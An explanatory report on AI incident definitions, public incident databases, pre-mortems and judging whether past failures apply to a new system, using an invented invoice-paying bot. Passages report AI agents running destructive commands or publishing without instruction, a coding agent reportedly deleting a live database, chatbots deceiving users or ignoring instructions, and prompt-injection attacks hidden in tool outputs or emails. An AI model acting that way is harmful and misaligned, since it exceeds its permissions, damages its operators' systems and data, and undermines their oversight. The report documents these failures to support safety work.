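# Learning from past incidents, pre-mortems and incident response planning for machine learning systems

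## What is an AI incident, and how can a team prepare for one?

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system contributes to harm to people, property or the environment. Examples include a self-driving car injuring a pedestrian and office software paying a supplier ten times the amount due. Many such systems use machine learning, so they learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Before launch, a team can check its design against past failures of other systems and hold a pre-mortem, an exercise in which the team assumes that the project has failed and writes down why. It can also agree on an incident response plan, which sets out who does what when somebody suspects an incident.

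### Incidents, near misses and hazards

McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, recalled how the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, grew out of a spreadsheet in 2018 and why its entries were called "incidents". "Accident" and "malfunction" left out intentional harm, "hazard" and "vulnerability" did not describe events, and "crash" and "recall" were too narrow.

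A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The term is older than AI, and CNA's *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025), a study for the US Department of Defense, applies it to events that could have had serious consequences but had few or none. A hazard is a condition of a system and its surroundings that can lead to harm. If a car's software does not reliably stop for school buses, the hazard exists from the day the software goes onto the road. It is a near miss when the car drives past a bus and narrowly avoids a child, and an incident under any definition if the car hits the child.

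Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether to include near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes them, but notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. In late 2025, the school district of Austin, Texas, complained to the robotaxi company Waymo about cars that drove past stopped school buses. According to a letter in the files of NHTSA, the US road safety agency, one car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the bus, while the student was still in the road. Nobody reported a collision, so whether this event counts as an incident depends on the definition.

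*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system had a role. The database's *Texas school children* page lists the Austin passes, of which there were at least 19, as a single incident, Incident 1300.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definitions many governments adopt, defines incidents differently. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) reserves "AI incident" for actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to one of these is an "AI hazard", a category that explicitly includes near misses. The bus pass is therefore a hazard. The OECD's "hazard" is wider than the engineer's because it includes events as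 well as conditions. The OECD's own news monitor does not keep to the distinction between incidents and hazards. The machine-written summary in its *Waymo Robotaxi AI Failures Lead to Safety Incidents and Regulatory Scrutiny* (2025) calls the passes "incidents".

The European Union's AI Act is narrower still. It defines only a "serious incident", which covers death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), who reproduce this list in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, read the definition as requiring harm that has actually occurred, which excludes near misses. The Act does not govern Texan roads, but even in Europe, passing a bus without hurting anyone would not meet the definition. A legal duty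 to report depends on that definition.

In the database's guide, Atherton and McGregor also count an event as a near harm only when something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, that is a near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually is not, because the safeguard was built in. The rule makes sense for a public archive, which would otherwise fill up with reports of safeguards working as intended. A team should probably log both kinds of event, since a safeguard that trips every day suggests a problem in the component that triggers it.

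### An invented example: the invoice bot

A hypothetical company uses a bot to pay its suppliers. The bot has two parts. A document reader, trained on thousands of old invoices, picks out the supplier, account number and amount from each new one. A software robot then enters these into the company's payment program and submits the payment.

The second part is robotic process automation (RPA), which uses software robots to carry out office tasks by operating other programs as a clerk would, opening windows, copying fields and clicking. An RPA robot follows steps scripted in advance, so the invoice bot can only read a number and pay it. An AI agent also acts through tools and accounts, but it chooses its steps as it goes. An agent settling an invoice might look up the contract, write to the supplier or try a second payment route.

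The bot handles 2,000 invoices in a ten-hour day, or one every 18 seconds. The invoices average 500 dollars, so the company pays out about a million dollars each day. Only payments above 10,000 dollars need a person's approval.

Now the reader misplaces a decimal point and turns 500 dollars into 5,000. Nobody reviews the payment because it is below the limit. A tenfold error on any invoice of 1,000 dollars or less would go unreviewed too, and most invoices are probably that small. The daily total wouldn't reveal the error either, because an extra 4,500 dollars adds less than half a percent. The approval rule checks the amount the bot read rather than the amount on the page, so an invoice for 20,000 dollars that the bot reads as 2,000 also escapes review.

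Money counts as property in these schemes. Perset and Aranda put financial harm under harm to property, and Atherton and McGregor list financial loss among the harms that qualify. The overpayment and the bus pass therefore come out differently:

| Definition | Robotaxi passes a stopped school bus, nobody hurt | Bot overpays a supplier by 4,500 dollars | Bank employee stops the overpayment in time |
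|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, in the guide by Atherton and McGregor | Incident | Incident | Incident, as a near harm |
| OECD, in the paper by Perset and Aranda | Hazard | Incident | Hazard |
| EU AI Act's "serious incident", in the text that Sidhu and colleagues quote | No | Hardly, since harm to property must be serious | No |

The database would usually not count a bad payment at all if the company's own approver catches it. The database's guide treats operators and workflows as part of the AI system, so the approver is a built-in safeguard.

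### Why machine learning strains ordinary software practice

Nearly every step of the process programmers normally use to fix failures works less well for machine learning systems. As Microsoft describes that process in a post on incident response, responders replay what happened, trace the path through the code, find the defect and patch it. Before the patch, the same input produced the same bad output, so if it no longer does, the fix has worked.

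First, there may be no defective line of code to find. An ordinary component has a written specification, and a bug is a departure from it. According to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a learned component's specification is its training examples. No line of code in the invoice reader specifies where a decimal point goes. Training adjusted millions of numerical settings until the reader's answers mostly matched the examples, and an engineer cannot inspect those settings to find out why 500 became 5,000. Microsoft warns that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating a single defect.

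A model can also get worse while its code stays the same. An early article on AI incident response, published by O'Reilly (2020), called this model decay: patterns in new data drift away from those in the training data, and accuracy falls. The article appeared when the COVID-19 pandemic had just made a great deal of training data out of date. Smaller changes can also reduce accuracy. Suppose that a supplier of the invented company moves its billing to Germany and starts to write 500,00 instead of 500.00. The reader's training data contained few decimal commas, but it will still return an amount, because existing methods have trouble recognising that a new input lies outside what the training data covered, as the National Academies committee points out.

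A generative model, the kind that writes text or images, may also give a harmful answer to a prompt today and a harmless answer to the same prompt tomorrow. Responders may therefore be unable to reproduce a failure, and a single clean test after the repair proves little, so Microsoft recommends a period of sustained monitoring instead. This applies less to the invoice bot, because a document reader with fixed settings will normally give the same answer for the same scan. However, a second, slightly tilted scan of the same page can produce a different answer.

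The errors are also hard to notice. When a conventional program fails, it often stops or displays an error message. A misread amount is still a valid number, so the payment program accepts it. If the change in format affects one invoice in twenty, and the reader makes each of those amounts ten times too high, the bot overpays ten suppliers an hour, by a total of 45,000 dollars at the average invoice, while every screen looks normal. Microsoft similarly notes that a gap in a content filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a reviewer sees the first. Automatic monitoring helps only in part. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

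The National Academies committee compares the 97.0% accuracy of a leading vision model on ImageNet, a standard test with labelled photographs, with the error rate of one in a billion that safety engineers commonly require. It concludes that learning methods alone cannot close this gap and that engineers have to design the surrounding system to cope with mistakes. Invoices differ from photographs, but the same rates can illustrate the gap for the bot. It would get 60 invoices wrong every day at 97% accuracy and 40 at 98%. At one error in a billion, it would get one wrong in about 500,000 working days. The textbook chapter *Safety* distinguishes reliability from safety: a model that errs less often is more reliable, but each error does the same harm unless something else prevents it. For the bot, that could be a rule that holds any payment that does not match the purchase order.

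The O'Reilly article acknowledges that other large software systems may also decay, grow too complex to audit and behave unpredictably, and claims only that AI makes these problems worse. One difference that seems new is that some wrong results are expected from a statistical model from the start, whereas a wrong result in ordinary software is a bug. A team can therefore plan for the model's errors.

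### The cycle of preparation

The team starts with records of past failures and asks, for each one, whether the same thing could happen in its own system, and why. This judgement is called incident transfer. For example, the builders of the invoice bot might find a case in which a document reader confused two number formats, and see that their own reader learned from invoices in only one format. In the pre-mortem, the team then looks for failures that are not in any record, such as one caused by a weakness that only the clerks in the payments office know about.

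The team records both sets of failures in a risk register, a list that gives each foreseen failure a preventive step, an owner and some evidence that the step works. For the misplaced decimal point, the step might be the check against the purchase order. The owner might be the head of payments, and the evidence might be a test with a hundred doctored invoices.

Some failures will still happen, and the response plan is for those. It names the person who may pause the payment queue. Pausing the queue puts the bot in its safe state, the condition it should be in when nobody can trust it to run. This is called containment, because it limits the harm before anyone knows the cause. Microsoft advises responders to stop the ongoing harm first and to investigate in parallel. After the investigation, the team writes a post-mortem, an account of what happened, why, and what will change. The post-mortem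 is added to the incident records, so this team and others have more past incidents to learn from.

Almost all of these practices began outside AI. Collecting failures comes largely from aviation. The AI Incident Database's stated model is air travel, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970 after decades of improvements to safety systems and training. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the database also took inspiration from computer security's CVE programme, a public catalogue of known security flaws in software. Response planning comes from computer security too. In 2020 the O'Reilly article reported no counterpart for AI and referred readers to the US government's guide to handling computer security incidents. The pre-mortem came from project management.

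The National Academies committee also uses aviation as a model for regulation. It proposes that operators of safety-critical systems with machine learning regularly report to an independent body any crash or near miss that follows from the system misinterpreting its surroundings, much as civil aviation already reports to the Federal Aviation Administration. That body would analyse the causes, and operators would have to remove them by upgrading systems already in use. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), Jonathan How, an MIT engineer on the committee, says that openness about incidents, including near misses, is essential to keeping the public's trust. The committee considered only physical harm, so its proposal covers robotaxis but not invoice bots. Near misses are still worth reporting when the harm would be financial, because a misread invoice that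 a bank employee happens to stop reveals the same fault as one that goes through, without the financial loss. Mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of such events, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

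## Where are past failures recorded, and what is missing from the records?

Most public records of AI failures start as news stories, which volunteers, editors or language models turn into searchable entries. Four collections cover AI systems of every kind: the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC, an OECD monitor and a tracker run by MIT researchers. The Agent Incident Registry, which appeared in September 2026, covers AI agents, including some robots and vehicles.

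### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in 2020. Its founder, McGregor (2021), argued in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that companies kept making the same mistakes with AI because the field had no collective memory of its failures. The launch announcement, Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, gave examples of how people might use the database. A risk officer at a social network about to add automatic translation could search for "translate" and find Incident 72, in which software turned a post reading "good morning" into "attack them" and police arrested the man who wrote it. No technology could rule out such errors at the time, but the officer could insist on labeling the text as a machine translation. An engineer working on a self-driving car could find Incident 36, in which a Chinese camera system shamed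 a woman for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a bus, and add pictures of people on vehicles to the car's safety tests.

Each record in the database is an incident, with a number and one or more attached reports. The reports are mostly news articles, with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. Anyone can submit a report. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit stories they happen to read, though some run searches or set up keyword alerts.

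Editors decide by hand whether a new report belongs to an existing incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. One headline reports that 54 workers received treatment, while another reports that 24 went to hospital. The editors attached both articles to the same incident, so a reader can see that the two numbers measure different things.

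Grouping is harder when the same failure keeps happening. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, news reports often lump together crashes of the same car model without the technical details needed to tell them apart. The editors proposed the term "variant" for an event with the same causes, similar harms and the same system as a known incident. A single incident number can therefore stand for one event or for many, as with the 19 or more school bus passes in Austin. The editors also keep a category called "issue" for harms that have not yet occurred or that nobody has detected.

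Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* that nearly every entry in the AI Incident Database has a title, a short description, a date, the organisation that allegedly ran the system, the people harmed and the system involved. Designers can search all of these fields and the text of the reports. Krawczyk and colleagues put the database at 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports in March 2026, about four reports per incident. By mid-November 2026, the incident numbers on its front page had reached 1828.

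### AIAAIC, the OECD monitor and the MIT tracker

Each record in AIAAIC ("AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies") covers an incident or a controversy. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that AIAAIC's editors rely mainly on news and trade media and accept submissions from the public. In September 2024 the collection held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues, on subjects including job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). A designer can look up records by risk, harm, sector, system and governance. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists these labels in a comparison of the general collections with its own.

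The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger and almost entirely automatic. A news platform groups articles that seem to cover the same event, and each group can become a record. Language models then classify the event as an incident, a hazard or neither, and write a summary. The records show the type of harm, the industry, the people affected and the AI system's task, and many also show how independently the system acted. Each record includes a machine-written explanation of why the event counts as an incident or a hazard.

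In November 2026 the monitor held about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Part of the difference comes from the monitor's broader scope. That month's entries include the airline Qantas cutting 850 jobs, recorded as an incident, and Norway's limits on new data centres, recorded as a hazard. Neither entry would help an engineer learn how a system failed. Duplication also adds to the total, because articles about the same event can become separate records if they appear more than four days apart. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, and found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained.

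The MIT tracker uses a language model to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database, and adds no new ones. It sorts each incident under five schemes, including the severity of the harm, the cause and the area of risk. A designer can use it to look up, for example, serious incidents that came from system failures rather than from malicious use. In a pilot study for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts separately classified ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The best language model, working from revised instructions, agreed with the experts' joint verdict at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. Because the experts agreed so little on severity, this is weak evidence that the model classifies severity reliably, and ten incidents are a small sample.

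A German company has pooled the collections at ai-incidents.eu, which started with 25,824 records from seven sources. Several of these records can describe the same event, according to Heute's *Wenn KI versagt*, an Austrian news report about the site.

### Classifying an incident by harm and by cause

The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, and the two most prominent classify different aspects of an incident. The AI Harm Taxonomy, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, classifies the harm that occurred. It covers an incident only if a coder can identify who or what was harmed, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The coder then separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights.

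The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, described in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022), classifies why an incident happened. Coders first label the system's goal, which the public nearly always knows. They then label its method, meaning the technology it uses, which outsiders can often find out, and finally the technical cause of the failure, which experts usually have to infer. They mark each label as "known" or "potential" so that readers don't later mistake a guess for a finding.

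Incident 1825 in the AI Incident Database is a bus crash in Toyooka, Japan, on 9 November 2026. An autonomous bus on its first day of service moved left to avoid a large oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. Nobody aboard was injured, and the city suspended the service.

A coder classifying the bus crash by harm would have the event (the collision), the system (the bus's driving software) and the link (the bus steered itself into the wall). The harm is less clear because the city's notice mentions no damage. If the crash damaged the bus or the wall, it counts as tangible harm to property. Otherwise, it is a near miss. The coder would need another source to decide which applies.

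When the incident is classified by cause, the system's goal is autonomous driving, which is labelled "known". The method might be a neural network that recognises vehicles in camera images, but this would be labelled "potential" because the city reported only that the bus had detected the oncoming vehicle. The software may have misjudged the distance to the wall or planned a path that left too little room. Both causes would also be "potential", since the city said the cause was unknown. If investigators determine the cause, an editor can change one of these labels to "known".

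Classifying incidents by harm helps a risk officer judge how badly things can go, but an engineer usually needs to know the cause. The builders of the invoice bot could read about dozens of overpayments and learn little if most of them came from fraud. They would learn more from a hospital system that misread a decimal comma in a laboratory result, even though the harm was completely different.

Most incidents have no such labels. In 2024, when the database held more than 750 incidents, coders had applied the CSET scheme to 214 of them and the Goals, Methods and Failures scheme to 188. Sidhu and colleagues found in 2026 that no scheme covered the whole database, so a search by cause will miss many incidents. The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme also applies only to technical failures. When a fraudster clones somebody's voice, the AI system has worked as intended, so there is no technical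 failure to classify.

### The Agent Incident Registry

General incident collections rarely record the details an engineer would want about an AI agent's failure, such as what set it off and how much the agent could do without asking. Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry to fill this gap. They searched 17 kinds of source, including existing incident databases, security advisories, court records, academic demonstrations and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They set aside another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a source to support them.

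Each record covers one event, attack campaign or distinct weakness, however many articles or victims there were, and includes a source link and a supporting quotation. A designer can look up the part of the system involved, the trigger, the agent's level of autonomy and the consequences. One curator assigned the labels. A second person checked them all but could see the curator's choices, so nobody knows how closely two independent coders would agree. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

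The registry separates realised harm, in which a real person or organisation suffered a consequence, from a demonstration that harm is possible. For example, in 2025 researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a company's data. There is no evidence that any customer lost data this way, so Kumar and colleagues count it as a demonstration. They also sort the records into four classes according to how the event came to light:

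| Disclosure class | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild: an attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure: something went wrong with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure: somebody reported a weakness in a product | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |

Overall, 184 of the 487 records (38%) involve realised harm. This figure is very weak evidence about agents, because it depends mainly on how many records come from each class. More than half are reports from researchers and companies about weaknesses that, with five exceptions, had not yet hurt anybody.

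The 92 safety failures matter because agent safety involves more than protection against hackers. In some cases agents ran destructive commands or published material without being told to, and in others physical systems lost control. The invoice bot's misplaced decimal point is the same general kind of failure, since the bot can pay ten times too much without anyone attacking it.

### Why counts are not failure rates

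The registry's figures on autonomy show how easily a reader can mistake a count for a failure rate. Kumar and colleagues looked at the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Realised harm occurred in 8% of the records for assistants, 8% for "copilots" that need a person's approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. It would be natural to conclude that a fully autonomous agent is almost seven times as dangerous as an assistant. The registry's underlying counts suggest a different explanation:

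| Level of autonomy | Records | Attacks and safety failures in real use | Records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) |
| Copilot that needs approval | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 (31%) | 40 (24%) |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 (56%) | 32 (54%) |

The last two columns are nearly the same. Most records about assistants come from security researchers, who usually publish a weakness before it has harmed anyone. More than half the records about fully autonomous agents come from real use, where an event tends to become public because it did harm. If researchers published a hundred harmless demonstrations against fully autonomous agents, the 54% would drop to 20% without the agents becoming any safer.

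Kumar and colleagues also calculated what the shares would be in the full catalogue if every level of autonomy had the same mix of classes. The results were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady rise. The registry is not enough to establish whether autonomy is harmful, because only two records of approval-gated copilots in the 336 come from real use, far too few for a comparison.

A single source can also have a large effect on the statistics. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. Excluding them raises the share of records with realised harm from 24% to 31%.

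Even a perfect mix of sources would not turn the counts into failure rates, because calculating a rate also requires the number of times that something could have gone wrong. Suppose a database lists ten overpayments by one invoice reader and two by another. If the first has read ten million invoices and the second 100,000, the first fails once per million invoices and the second 20 times per million, even though the second has fewer recorded incidents. No incident database records how many invoices a product has read, and the manufacturer seldom publishes the number.

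The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as cited in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). The 55% rise could mean that AI systems became more dangerous, that more people used them or that more people reported failures.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these explanations for one type of harm. They estimated how many conversations Americans had with chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but the total number of conversations on the subject tripled from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%. Over the same period, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two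 to twelve. Chatbots were probably getting safer per conversation while doing more harm in total, but anyone who relied on the entries alone would have thought they were getting much worse. This rough estimate assumes that figures OpenAI published about ChatGPT hold for other chatbots, and the researchers calculated a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per use had fallen.

Incident counts sometimes rise because an editor searched for more cases. The database added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports of fake election videos in Kosovo prompted a search through older local coverage, and warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

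### What the records leave out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a failure and a database. For the invoice bot's 4,500-dollar overpayment to get through, somebody would first have to notice the missing money and then blame the document reader rather than, say, a clerk's typing error. The company would have to keep a record, and the record would have to reach somebody willing to report it. A contributor or a news-monitoring program would have to pick up the report, and the event would have to fit the database's definition of an incident. The researchers give no pass rates, but if half of the incidents that reached each filter passed it, only one in 64 would reach the database.

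Some incidents are more likely to be recorded than others. A fatal robotaxi crash in an American city will almost certainly be recorded, because police, regulators and reporters all pay attention to it. A credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably won't be. Failures in office automation are also less likely to be recorded, because a company whose system overpays a supplier can usually ask for the money back and has no reason to tell the press.

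Which incidents get recorded depends on where the reports come from. The Loss of Control Observatory collects posts on the social network X about AI systems that deceive users or ignore instructions. It had logged more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 by the time of Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu*, a Croatian news report. Most of the posts came from programmers who use AI in their work. The Observatory therefore records many small failures that no newspaper would print, but it would rarely record one noticed by a payments clerk.

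Near misses are especially scarce in the records. Of the 92 safety failures in the Agent Incident Registry, only five caused no actual harm. Harmless slips are probably far more common than harmful ones, so nearly all of them must be missing. Kumar and colleagues note that people seldom report controls that worked. A near miss often shows which safeguard stopped the harm, so designers who read only about disasters learn almost nothing about which protections succeeded.

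The records also contain little technical detail. For 390 of the 487 events in the registry, the sources do not show how the system's safeguards performed. The extent of the agent's access to tools, one of the first things an engineer would ask about, is unknown for all 487. News reports are not written to answer such questions, and the editors of the AI Incident Database point out that even the company running a system may have kept inadequate logs or lost them.

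Companies could fill many of these gaps. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers and operators can collect comprehensive data about their own systems, while public databases contain only what someone published or volunteered. McGregor had expected companies and governments to share incident data, but reports in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that after eight years this has not happened as hoped.

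McGregor's main explanation is legal. A person who sues for damages must show harm, and an incident report is a written account of harm. Courts can order a company to give such documents to the other side, so an honest analysis of a failure may help the next plaintiff. The risk has grown recently. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Many companies do collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as complaints, bug reports and reports of flaws in models, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

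This account comes from long experience rather than from a study of companies, but it is plausible. Liability is unlikely to be the full explanation, though, since airlines also face lawsuits after crashes. Aviation has a long history of mandatory incident reporting, as Pittaras and McGregor point out, and AI has no general equivalent. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement that authorities pool or publish them. Robotaxis are a partial exception, because a US order requires companies to report crashes.

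McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements. The invoice company might write a rule that the bot must hold any invoice with an ambiguous decimal sign, without describing the payment that prompted it. The lesson would then reach the company's engineers but not other companies. McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, because ways to share information about software vulnerabilities already exist and the politics are easier. The resulting records would presumably leave out failures with no attacker, at least at first.

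### What a biased collection can still show

Despite these gaps, one well-documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible, even if the case is unusual. After a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database in 2025, other teams had reason to check what their own agents could delete, even without knowing how often such failures happen. A good record also shows how the failure happened, which gives engineers something to test. If the entries are accurate and duplicates have been removed, the number of recorded incidents also sets a minimum for the true number.

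Kumar and colleagues used their registry in this way to examine InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents that combines 17 tools with 62 attacks. Each test hides an attacker's instruction in the data that one of the agent's tools returns, and checks whether the agent obeys it. Because every test involves an attacker, an agent could pass them all and still wipe a disk after misunderstanding an ordinary request. The 92 safety failures in the registry show that this gap matters, though nobody knows how common such failures are. To cover them, testers would have to vary the agent's workload and permissions, or interrupt it halfway through a task, without adding any malicious text.

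A search that finds no past cases is much weaker evidence than one that finds some. If the builders of the invoice bot find no case of a document reader confusing number formats, they should still test theirs on German invoices, because this mistake could happen every week in payments offices without anyone recording it in a database.

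## How can a team tell whether a past incident could happen to its own system?

A search of incident records may turn up dozens of cases, and the team then has to decide which apply to its own design. McGregor (2021), in *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms*, wanted the AI Incident Database to ensure that a harm nobody had imagined could happen only once. That can only work if the builders of a new system recognise an old failure from a different product, often in a different industry. A team can make this judgement, known as incident transfer, by hand. Since 2024, researchers have also built tools that suggest which incidents to look at.

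### Comparing a system with past incidents by hand

Checking whether a past incident could happen to a system is most useful while the design is still easy to change. Engineers in other fields, including aviation, railways and chemicals, keep databases of failures for this purpose. *Learning From Software Failures* (2025) notes that faults in these fields can be very expensive to fix once a system is built.

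The team begins by describing its own system under five headings. For the invoice bot, the description might look like this:

| Heading | Invoice bot |
|---|---|
| Task | Reads the supplier, account number and amount on each invoice, then pays it |
| Data | Thousands of old invoices, nearly all with decimal points |
| Users | Clerks in the payments office, plus suppliers who never see the bot |
| Authority | Can make any number of payments of up to 10,000 dollars each without approval |
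| Safeguards | A person approves larger payments, but the rule relies on the amount that the bot read |

The team next searches for candidate incidents. A search for "invoice" finds only cases that involve invoices, so the team should also search for words from the other rows, such as "decimal", "duplicate payment" or "without approval". These searches will still miss some cases, because the general collections rarely record an agent's authority or what triggered its failure.

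For each candidate incident, the team asks which circumstances enabled the failure, whether those circumstances are present in its own system, and what would prevent a similar outcome. These three questions come from *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026).

Suppose the search finds an incident in which a trading program flooded a stock exchange with unintended orders, as happened to the American firm Knight Capital in 2012. In this invented version, the program could commit the firm's money without anyone approving each order. The exchange accepted every order because each was valid in form, and no limit on the total stopped the losses from growing. The same conditions apply to the invoice bot. It pays most invoices without approval, a misread amount is still a valid number, and nothing limits what it can pay out in an hour or a day. The bot could therefore fail in a similar way, even though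 it doesn't trade shares.

A limit on total orders would have stopped the trading program, so the team might give the bot a similar limit. The team would need to choose the limit carefully. In the earlier example, a change of format made the bot overpay by 45,000 dollars an hour on top of the usual 100,000. A limit of 1.2 million dollars a day would stop it only after more than eight hours, when it had overpaid by about 370,000 dollars. A limit of 125,000 dollars an hour would stop it after 52 minutes, when it had overpaid by about 39,000 dollars.

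Now suppose the search also finds an incident in which a chatbot gave a company's accounts staff the wrong payment terms for a supplier. This failure does not transfer to the invoice bot. The chatbot did harm because it composed an answer in its own words and the staff relied on it, and the invoice bot doesn't give anyone advice. The failure doesn't transfer even though this chatbot looks much more like the invoice bot, in that both deal with suppliers and payments in an accounts office.

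Tang and colleagues point out that a team that rules out a past incident because of an existing safeguard has still learned something about its product's risks. The team now knows that removing the safeguard could expose the product to that kind of incident.

It can be hard to decide how similar two failures must be. "Software made a mistake with money" describes both the chatbot and the trading program but doesn't suggest a remedy. "A fault in the code that sends orders to the exchange" is too specific to apply to a payments office. Under a definition in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026), a developer can treat a failure as new if the existing fixes for earlier failures would not address it. A team can apply the same idea to past incidents by asking whether one concrete fix would have caught both the old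 failure and the one it fears. The hourly limit would catch both the trading program's failure and the invoice bot's.

Organisational conditions may also enable a failure. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws lessons for AI from disasters in other fields and groups them by the kind of organisational error involved, since such errors might recur in any industry. For the invoice bot, the team could ask who at the trading firm would have received the first sign of trouble, and whether its own clerks have anyone to tell when a supplier mentions an overpayment.

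People are not very good at recalling relevant incidents from memory. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) cites experiments in which surface similarity affected which past cases people could recall, even though people prefer analogies in which the underlying relations match. According to *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025), training that emphasises structure over superficial resemblance improves the quality of analogical reasoning. Without prompting, a payments team will probably think of other invoice problems and not of an incident at a stock exchange. The written description helps the team think beyond invoices because its rows on authority and safeguards barely mention them.

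Limited evidence suggests that reading about failures changes how people design. *Incorporating Failure Knowledge into Design Decisions for IoT Systems* (2022) compared the effects of failure stories and design guidelines on students designing internet-connected devices. The stories worked as well as the guidelines in helping students judge which decisions were critical. They also encouraged reasoning about safety, which the guidelines constrained. The sample was small and the questionnaire measured what students intended to do, so the result is only suggestive.

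### Comparing texts: Farsight

The first of the tools, Farsight (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), looks for related incidents while somebody is still drafting a prompt, the written instructions that turn a general language model into, say, an email summariser. Farsight converts the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same for more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database and measures how close each report is to the prompt. Two thresholds, 0.69 and 0.75, sort the reports into irrelevant, remotely relevant and moderately relevant. The researchers chose these values after an experiment with 1,000 random prompts.

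The user sees a warning symbol with the number of related reports and can open a list of up to 30 headlines. A language model also suggests how people might use the product, who might be affected and how they might be harmed. In the full version, the user can edit and extend these suggestions in a tree diagram.

Farsight uses the number of similar reports as a rough measure of risk, but this number also depends on what newspapers cover. A report with similar text can also be about a different failure. In an invented scenario that illustrates the tool, a teacher builds an application to give feedback on pupils' essays, and most of the articles it finds are about pupils who use AI to cheat.

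Wang and colleagues tested Farsight on 42 people at Google. Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms from an email summariser, without help. Participants then worked on a classifier for toxic text with one of three aids, 14 people to each: Farsight, a lighter version without the tree diagram, or a written guide that combined Microsoft's method for anticipating harms with a published list of harm types. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help.

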